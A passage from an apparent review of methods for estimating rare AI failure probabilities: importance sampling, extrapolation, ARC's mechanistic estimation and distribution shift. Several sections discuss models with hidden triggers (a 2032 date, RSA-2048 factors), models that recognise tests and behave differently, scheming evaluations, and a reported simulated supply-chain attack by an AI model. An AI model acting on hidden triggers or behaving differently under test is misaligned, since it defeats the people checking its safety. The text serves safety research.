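Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. In most of them, the "failure" was that a chosen token appeared anywhere in the output. They picked such events because they could calculate the true probability precisely. For each ordinary run, they added up the probability of the token at every step until it appeared. The average of these sums estimates the probability that the token appears at all, and it can be accurate to about 1% even if the token never appears in any run. A developer who defines failure by a single token could use this calculation instead of Iterative Unalignment. The test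 shows how well Iterative Unalignment might do on failures without this shortcut.

For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of about 16, on average over events rarer than one in 10 million.

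The method's main weakness is that it needs a good surrogate for the real failure. Suppose an agent might gain extra permissions and then delete important data. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, which every such failure must include. If the surrogate also favours harmless behaviour, the copy wastes some samples. If it misses a route to the failure, the copy may rarely take that route, and the estimate will be too low. Yang and colleagues stress that the weights of the sampled outputs, even when they are similar, cannot certify that the copy covers failures it has not produced.

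### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach avoids weights altogether. Developers often have a less safe version of a model, on which the failure is common. Logit Path Extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri published in May 2026, blends the two versions' token scores at every step:

blended score = α × (original's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe version's score)

Setting α = 1 gives the original model, and α = 0 gives the less safe one. The method measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1.

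Suppose the failure rate is 40% at α = 0.6 and falls by a factor of three with each 0.05 increase in α. Extrapolating eight more steps to α = 1 gives 0.4/3⁸, or about 6 in 100,000. If the true factor were 2.5, the rate would be about 26 in 100,000, so a modest error in the slope changes the estimate about fourfold.

Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and on a copy with its refusal direction removed. They selected harmful requests that the model refused in all 100 attempts, then divided them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method distinguished the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs.

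The test measures only how well a method ranks the requests, so a method that overestimated every probability a hundredfold would score just as well. The factor of 30 is therefore little evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used a version that sampled directly from the less safe copy, without the mixing, switching or choice of settings that Angell and colleagues use to stabilize the weights. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in one model and say it may not hold elsewhere.

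Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a similar path for fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. In one example, a developer trains Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time. The failure is an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The method blends the fine-tuned model with the original, then continues past the original, exaggerating the reverse of what the training did.

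Their method needs only one batch of graded outputs, typically 1,024, because the failures in it also give the slope. At every token, the software can already calculate how fast the token's log-probability changes as the exaggeration grows. Adding up these rates gives the rate for the whole output, and averaging that over the sampled failures gives the slope of the log failure rate at that point. Before any grading, a scan of ungraded outputs finds a place on the path where the line looks straight.

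The estimate for a target further down the path is then

rate at the measured point × e^(−slope × distance)

In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at a distance of 5.5 from the fine-tuned model. With an invented slope of 1.5, the estimate would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or 3 in 100,000.

The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, so the experiment is a rare direct test of under-coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues ran enough ordinary samples to see at least five failures for each of 41 targets. Of the extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The targets below come from longer programs, which can fail in several ways. The last column gives the share of the original model's failures that also appeared among the altered model's failures.

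| Measured failure rate | Extrapolated estimate, relative to measured | Importance-sampling estimate, relative to measured | Share of failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.9 in 10,000 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate was 77 times lower than the measured rate. The usual measure of uncertainty, a 95% interval calculated by resampling the batch, ran from 0.8% to 2% of the measured rate, so it did not reveal the error. Where coverage was high, importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods.

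A developer wouldn't have the last column, because filling it in requires the ordinary samples that the method is meant to avoid. Comparing the two estimates can reveal some errors. In the first row they differ by a factor of 100, which would signal a problem. In the third row they differ by only a factor of three, even though both are far too low.

The method needs the token probabilities of both models and a fine-tuning step that changed the failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on short pieces of code from fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B.

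### Giving promising outputs more attempts

Under-coverage occurs because the altered model's outputs differ from the original's. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and change how many attempts each partial output gets.

Suppose 1,000 replies are in progress, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few tokens, 990 look like refusals and ten look as if they might turn harmful. The method copies the ten until there are 500 and thins the 990 to 500. Each copy of a possibly harmful reply now has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and each refusal has 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The replies then continue separately, and the method regroups them every few tokens. The final estimate is the total weight of the replies that end up harmful.

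Bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because each group's total weight stays the same at every regrouping. Early in a reply, Liu and colleagues group by the model's activations, which can carry signs of what is coming before the text does. Later they group by a program's score for the text so far.

The gains were modest in a test on TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. The task was to estimate the chance of a toxic continuation to one prompt. A reference run of about a million ordinary samples gave an estimate of 1.24 in 100,000, based on only about 13 toxic stories. The best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was worse still.

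Liu and colleagues also ran their own version of Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. Its estimates varied so much between runs that it was about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling by the same measure. TinyStories has no safety training to undo, so this may be an unfavourable case for steering. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's average errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the steered version. However, those failures had probabilities of 0.25% to 4%, which ordinary sampling can measure.

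The advantage is clearest when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of failure in one test from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. With the old samples, the estimate from one of their groupings was off by 1%, while the steered method's estimate was 58% too low. Its altered model had been steered toward the old definition and rarely wrote the stories that now counted as failures.

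### Splitting a rare event into common steps

*Multilevel splitting* also copies promising samples, but it divides the path to failure into a series of levels. The probability of reaching the last level is the probability of reaching the first, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on. If each of nine steps has a one in ten chance, the probability of failure is one in a billion, but each step happens often enough to measure easily.

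Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the single-token task of Wu and Hilton. They work on the activations just before the model's final step because, unlike words, activations can be changed by small amounts. A sample's level is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the failure occurs when this difference reaches zero. At each level, the method discards the samples with the lowest differences, copies the rest, and changes each copy slightly so that the copies differ.

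Judging which moves are plausible requires knowing how often each activation occurs with real inputs. Parulekar and Liu approximate this frequency with a curve fitted to ordinary activations. Splitting gave an estimate of zero less often than searching for inputs did. But it estimates the probability under the fitted curve, and where the curve had the wrong tail, notably for hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low.

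### A random walk through replies

Dorman and colleagues use a *Markov chain*, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. Each position is a complete text. At every step, the method cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a probability that favours extreme scores. In the long run, the walk visits each text with a frequency proportional to

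e^(−λ × score) × P(text)

where λ sets how strongly the walk leans towards extreme scores. Dorman and colleagues ran walks at many values of λ and combined them with 200,000 ordinary samples. A standard method from chemistry calculates the weights that undo the bias.

They tested it on TinyStories-8M with 100-token completions of a single prompt. In one experiment the score was a readability index, so the rare event was a children's story written at an adult reading level. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples, the walks reached texts many times rarer than any that ordinary sampling found. Some scored very high because the model got stuck repeating "ru", in one case more than 50 times in a character's invented name.

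No independent reference exists for those far tails, so Dorman and colleagues checked whether the walks had converged. They discarded runs that disagreed with one another and compared the results with those from half as many steps. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, and they conclude only that the order of magnitude is probably right.

The method can work with only the ability to request completions, so outsiders could in principle use it on a commercial model. However, it needs a score that changes gradually. A yes-or-no failure doesn't indicate which direction the walk should take, and when Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

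### How to score an estimate

Comparing these methods requires scoring their estimates against the true probability, and the obvious ways of doing so work badly for rare events. If the true probability is one in a million, squared error penalizes an estimate ten times too high about 80 times as much as an estimate of zero, so a method that always estimates zero scores well.

Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate p̂:

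p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. They fitted the formula using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a real failure.

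Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)ᵃ dt, integrating from p to p̂

The small number ε prevents division by zero. With a = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With a = 1.5, the loss penalises underestimates and overestimates by the same factor about equally, and larger values of a penalise underestimates more. The loss is also a *proper* score, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their honest estimate.

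Which method does best depends on a. At a = 1.5, splitting did better than an activation-modeling method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. At a = 2, the activation-modeling method did better because it tends to overestimate, and underestimates receive the heaviest penalties. Whether one method counts as more accurate than another therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

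Another reason Yang and colleagues avoid averages is that one huge weight can dominate an experiment's average error, yet may not appear in the runs carried out. They instead report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated estimates stay within.

### How far the checks reach

The methods differ in the smallest probability at which their estimates have been checked independently, against either a very large ordinary sample or a direct calculation.

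| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Smallest probability checked | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Weights, and a known source of inputs | The search finds inputs that trigger the output | 1 in a billion | Four-layer transformer |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | The steered model produces every important kind of failure | About 1 in 10,000 | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) |
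| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | The surrogate favours every important route to the failure | 1 in a billion | Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) |
| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores of the model and a less safe version | The log failure rate follows a straight line | 1 in 100,000, for ranking only | Qwen 3 (4 billion) |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | The log failure rate follows a straight line | A few in 100,000 | Qwen3 (8 billion) |
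| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations, and control over sampling | The groups separate promising outputs from others | About 1 in 80,000, on a 33-million-parameter model | Llama-3.1 (8 billion) |
| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations and the final layer | The fitted curve matches real activations in the tail | 1 in a billion | Four-layer transformer |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Completions | The score changes gradually and the walks settle down | About 1 in a million | TinyStories (8 million) |

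All three checks at one in a billion concern whether a particular token appears, and two of them use toy transformers. For harmful or faulty answers from models with billions of parameters, the lowest probabilities checked are between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Estimates such as Angell and colleagues' 5 in a trillion are far below that range, as are the probabilities in the far tails of Dorman and colleagues' distributions.

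Extending the checks takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary runs. If the event is a harmful answer, a grader would also have to judge every run with almost no false alarms.

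## Estimating failure probability from a model's internals

Most of the methods in the previous section need examples of the failure, from an altered model or unusual inputs. If a search for inputs finds none, the estimate is zero. The Alignment Research Center, which does mostly theoretical research, wants to estimate how likely a failure is without finding an input that causes it.

Its basic example is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if the action scores too high on 20 measures at once. Researchers study the model and find, for each measure, an internal feature that pushes the score up. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

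(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10⁴⁰ runs, but 10,000 runs are enough to measure each feature's rate to within about 10%. Even if all 20 measured rates were 10% too high, the estimate would be only about seven times too high.

The assumption of independence matters far more. Suppose one input in a million activates all 20 features together, perhaps because they all respond to the same rare topic. The true probability is then about one in a million, 34 orders of magnitude above the estimate that assumes independence. Each feature's rate rises only from 1% to 1.0001%, and a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the rare topic. To estimate the probability correctly, researchers would have to find the shared cause by studying how the model works.

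The Alignment Research Center doesn't think its estimates must be precise, because it mainly wants to detect models that misbehave on purpose. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. According to the Center, catastrophic actions are so complicated that a harmless model would almost never take one by accident. A model waiting for an opportunity would take them far more often, even if still too rarely to show up in tests. An estimate would be useful if it could tell these two models apart.

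### Pushing a distribution through the layers

A layer of a simple neural network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a fixed function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary test runs one input at a time through all the layers. The layer-by-layer method instead works with an approximate description of all the inputs at once:

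1. Describe the inputs by a mean for each number and a covariance for each pair, which measures how much the two vary together.
2. Calculate the means and covariances after the first layer, and replace the true distribution with the bell curve that has the same ones.
3. Do the same for every later layer, including those of the detector, which is itself a neural network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.
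4. Read off the probability that the final description gives to the output 1.

For a number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean after ReLU is 0.40 and the variance is 0.34.

A toy network illustrates the method's accuracy. It takes two independent standard normal inputs, applies ReLU to each, adds the results and fails if the total exceeds a threshold. The method approximates the total as a normal distribution with mean 0.80 and variance 0.68.

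| Threshold | True failure probability | Layer-by-layer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 7 billion |

The estimate is reasonable for a common event but about 75,000 times too low for the rarest one. ReLU cuts off the lower half of each bell curve, so the total has a lopsided distribution, and very high values are much more common than under the fitted bell curve. Estimates based only on means and covariances are therefore unreliable for rare failures.

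Another version of the method describes each layer's activations as a sum of independent features with varying strengths. Researchers would calculate a layer's features from those of the layer before, so a rare feature would not have to appear in any sampled data. It is hard to decide which features to keep. The Alignment Research Center points out that a "lethality" feature might help greatly in predicting a catastrophe but be almost useless for describing typical activations, and the standard measure of fit counts only how well a feature describes typical activations. In 2024 the center left the choice of a better measure as an open problem, and none of its methods had yet beaten importance sampling.

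### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton tested a related idea on the same task as their searches for inputs, estimating how often a small transformer chooses a particular token. Their method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, looks only at the activations just before the model's final step. It splits each activation into a part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and a remainder b, which is uncorrelated with a. It then treats the two parts as independent, so that the a from any run can be combined with the b from any other. The estimate is the share of all n² combinations that would make the model choose the target token:

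(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives the token) / n²

Using 65,536 runs gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Sorting the a parts first allows the successful combinations to be counted without checking each pair.

Suppose the token appears only when a and b each take an unusual value, and each does so in one run out of 10,000. The token's probability is then one in 100 million, so the 65,536 runs will almost certainly not produce it. But on average, about 6.6 runs will have the right a and 6.6 will have the right b. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 produce the token, or one in 100 million.

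The gain disappears if the token depends almost entirely on one part. If a alone had to take a one-in-100-million value, no run would contain it and the estimate would be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore look for a direction that makes the token depend about equally on both parts. To find it, they rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then choose the direction of the shortest vector that produces the token. The method can still go wrong if a and b are uncorrelated but not independent.

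Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than ordinary sampling and than fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, but worse than the searches for inputs. In the discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, called this a negative but inconclusive result for the Center's approach.

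Wu and Hilton give two reasons to continue anyway. One is that searching for inputs sometimes can't work. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string designed so that finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible. Importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

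Their other reason is that developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause the failure and train on them. Training against an estimate that didn't require such inputs could reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

### Wide networks with random weights

The Center's strongest result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. They draw its weights at random, fix them, and estimate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Averaging N sampled outputs gives an expected squared error of 1/N times the output's variance.

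Their method, *cumulant propagation*, extends the layer-by-layer approach by carrying all cumulants up to a chosen order K from one layer to the next. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from one. In the toy network, the third-order cumulant would capture the lopsidedness that spoiled the estimates.

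This works well in wide networks because different neurons in a layer are only weakly related. If a layer has n neurons, the covariance between two of them is typically of the order of 1/√n, which is 1/16 for a width of 256. The formula for the next layer's covariances is a series in powers of this number, so its later terms soon become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink this way, so Wu and colleagues handle the variance terms separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

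With the corrections, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the computation needed grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation in networks with four hidden layers of width 256. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Sampling often took less running time because, according to the paper, the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise their code.

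The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a probability. They compared the K = 3 version of their method with sampling that used about the same amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. With that many samples, the sampling estimate is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about one in 5,700. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, where sampling would need about 6.3 million samples to do as well. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million.

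Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers could in principle use them for training. Ordinary training may never sample a very rare, very harmful event and so may not teach the model to avoid it. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering the estimated error. This worked but took slightly more computation than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less accurate once the smaller network's weights were no longer random.

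### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center believes that much more is possible. Its *AlgZoo* describes the Center's *matching sampling principle*, roughly, as the conjecture that some mechanistic estimation procedure, given suitable advice, is at least as accurate as random sampling for any amount of computation.

Eric Neyman (2025) makes this precise in *ARC progress update*. For every type of network, one estimation procedure should work for all settings of the weights. Each setting should have an explanation of the network's structure that is no longer than the weights, though people need not be able to understand it. Given that explanation and the computing time for N sampled runs, the procedure should have an average squared error no larger than that of an estimate from the N runs. The procedure must also answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because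 otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the main idea is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Michael Winer, illustrates this with the problem of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 600 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator might instead assume that each number has a 50% chance, independently of the others. The 1,000 results then provide no information about the remaining numbers, so the estimate rises only from 50% to 50.00001%.

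In this example the sampler would be right to suspect that something was wrong, because chance would almost never produce 600 out of 1,000. The Center claims that such a surprise always has a structural cause, and that explaining that cause would correct the mechanistic estimate. Mechanistic estimation would have an advantage over sampling when a model behaves well in every test but has a hidden trigger. The estimator would not count a thousand good results as evidence about the untested inputs, so it would have to find the reason for the good behaviour in the weights.

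Neyman proposes building the explanation during training, as the structure forms. If this took as much computation as training, it would double the total computation, which Neyman considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until its estimated probability of catastrophe was low enough.

So far the evidence for the principle comes mainly from random problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling for several kinds of random mathematical object besides wide random networks, including random logic puzzles. These cases need no explanation, because random objects have no special structure to explain.

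### From random networks to trained ones

Even very small trained networks are much harder. *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. In the task the Alignment Research Center has studied most, the network reads a sequence of numbers and must give the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
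|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

Researchers calculated the smallest network's failure rate from its weights, which has rarely been done for a trained network. The network's answer depends on the sign of a weighted difference between the two numbers. The two weights should be equal, but in some regions they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network gives the wrong answer when the two numbers are almost the same. The share of such inputs, calculated geometrically, is about one in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000. Measuring that rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs.

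This analysis checked each region of inputs separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute. One tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. Most of the other neurons have too many connections to understand in this way, and the errors from approximating each neuron add up. By contrast, 10,000 random sequences would be enough to measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Center would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. Phi-4, the largest model in the importance-sampling experiments, has about 32 million times as many parameters.

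Cumulant propagation doesn't carry over directly to trained networks because it starts from bell curves and tracks only the simplest departures from them. In a trained network, a few complicated departures may matter most, and the method would need extra information about which ones to track. Even random networks are difficult when they are deep. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the center's methods break down as depth grows, and announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers.

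### When layers repeat a computation

Layer-by-layer modelling has a flaw that better statistics about each layer won't fix. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a function h(x) that looks random and equals 1 for half of all inputs. The first layer of a network passes on both x and y = h(x). The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y, so the output is always 1. But if h is too complicated for the method to connect y with x, the method treats y and the recalculated h(x) as independent and estimates a 50% chance that the output is 1.

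Repetition can also make the method underestimate the probability of failure. Suppose a failure requires 20 checks to come out positive, and all 20 are copies of h(x) in different layers. The method would multiply 20 factors of one half and estimate a probability of about one in a million, but the true probability is one half.

The Center replies that a better method would detect the repeated computation and treat h(x) as a single coin flip. This requires modelling all the layers together, which creates a new dilemma. If the model of the activations includes combinations that no real input could produce, a network that checks its own consistency will seem to fail when it never does. If the model includes only possible combinations, it corresponds to some set of real inputs, and it can give a failure a positive probability only if one of those inputs causes it. The method then has to search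 for bad inputs again.

The Center suggests solving this by tracking summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, without requiring them to come from any actual distribution. Cumulant propagation tracks statistics of this kind, but it still works one layer at a time. Repetition isn't a problem in random MLPs because each layer has its own independent weights. Neyman expects random recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, to be much harder.

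### When exact answers are out of reach

No efficient method can accurately estimate the average output of every program, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. For example, a 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", all of which a solution must satisfy. If a model caused a catastrophe exactly when its input solved a particular puzzle, anyone who could tell whether its failure probability was zero could also tell whether the puzzle had a solution. This is believed to be infeasible in general for large puzzles.

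A reasonable guess is still possible. Three different yes-or-no variables have eight combinations of values, and each condition rules out one, so a random answer satisfies the condition with probability 7/8. If the conditions were independent, a random answer would satisfy all C of them with probability

(7/8)ᶜ

For 100 conditions, that is about one in 630,000. This is exactly the average over randomly chosen puzzles, but a particular puzzle may have no solution.

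The guess could be badly wrong if someone chose the puzzle because it has many solutions. The Alignment Research Center replies that an estimate doesn't have to be accurate for every conceivable model, but only has to use the information available to the training process. If training, an efficient process, selected a dangerous puzzle, it had the information needed to do so, and an estimator that followed training step by step could use the same information.

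This reply depends on access to training. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything useful from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, and an outside auditor with only the weights could not study its training instead. Winer also says that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice.

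### The need for a detector

All these estimates require a definition of catastrophe that a computer can evaluate. The Alignment Research Center assumes a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophic action and that a useful model would almost never trigger, but admits that it doesn't know how to build one.

Its default plan is to use the weaker, trusted checker from the discussion of graders. The checker could take more time than the stronger model, question that model about each part of its plan, run its own experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand. It might still miss some harmful actions completely or raise too many false alarms. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and harmless actions might fool the checker in a similar way.

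The Center hopes to compare how the model produced an action with how it normally produces good results, and so catch actions that look harmless for the wrong reasons. Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. In 2024 the Center thought it was more likely to fail at estimating probabilities than at defining a catastrophe whose probability is worth estimating.

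### Is the problem solvable at all?

Matolcsi, who left the Alignment Research Center in early 2025, argues in posts on the forum LessWrong that estimating such low probabilities is extremely hard and may be impossible. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, published by the Center, recommends the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to the Center's work.

One of Matolcsi's examples is estimating how likely a chatbot is, when prompted with ten random words, to write at least 100 words and end with a particular death threat. A story could reach that ending by countless unlikely routes, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

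Another problem is that some correlations exist in the world and not in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. Multiplying the three rates gives one in 125 billion. But people who write extremely unkind prompts may also write more untrue ones, so the actual probability could be far higher.

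Winer replies that researchers can learn about the world by sampling, because nobody has optimised the world to fool them, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. Researchers would measure what users send and analyse mechanistically what the model does with it. This division of labour is sensible, but samples reveal little about combinations of properties too rare to appear in them.

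A hostile model could also wait for a signal that testers can't produce. Neyman mentions a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factorise. A random guess at one of the factors would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries, so if testers used random guesses as inputs, even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be too small to notice. But the model might expect someone to publish the factors eventually. The Center says the estimate must include whatever the model knows about its future inputs, but it has no method for extracting that knowledge yet.

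In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Center and returned to lead it in 2026, divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which he puts at less than 50-50. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

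## Predicting failure rates in real use

Even an exact failure probability calculated from a model's weights would hold only for the mix of inputs used in the calculation. Distribution shift can change the failure rate far more than the choice of statistical method changes the estimate.

To see why, sort the queries into kinds. If a share sₖ of queries belongs to kind k, and the system fails on that kind with probability fₖ, the per-trial failure probability is

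p = Σ sₖ × fₖ

The failure rate measured in a test depends on each kind of query's share of the test set. Suppose three systems each fail on one test query in a billion. If a particular kind of query causes a system's failures, that kind makes up one query in 1,000 in real use.

| Where the risk lies in the test | Failure rate in service | Failures a day at 2.6 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all queries | 1 in a billion | 2.6 |
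| One query in a million is risky and fails one time in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2,600 |
| One query in a billion is risky and always fails | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 million |

The failure rate in service can be at most R times the rate in testing, where R is the largest factor by which any kind of query is more common in service than in testing. In the last row, R is a million. By comparison, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the upper bound from a failure-free test by only 2.3. If the test mix lacks a kind of query that occurs in service, R has no limit.

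An attacker who finds a one-in-a-billion query can make it a million times more common by publishing it, and attackers can automate the search. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

Conditions of use can also change without anyone acting maliciously. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal habits among such changes. For the typical kind of misbehaviour they tracked, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

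A new model version changes the failure probabilities fₖ even if usage stays the same, so a clean record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install.)

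### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also differ from real use because the model may notice it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort them into real use and evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, but between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

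The worry is that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In tests for scheming (covert pursuit of a goal the developer did not intend), 62% of transcripts contained reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A monitoring model rated the influence of this reasoning on the model's decisions at about 50 out of 100 on average in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations.

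Suppose a model fails one time in 1,000 when it believes a situation is real and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will fail about once per 100,000 tests and 95 times per 100,000 real conversations. Tests can also overestimate the failure rate, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may be more willing to do damage. Such a belief seems to have mattered in some of the incidents of 2026.

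### Deployment Simulation, step by step

Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested, tries to remove both problems by using real conversations as the test.

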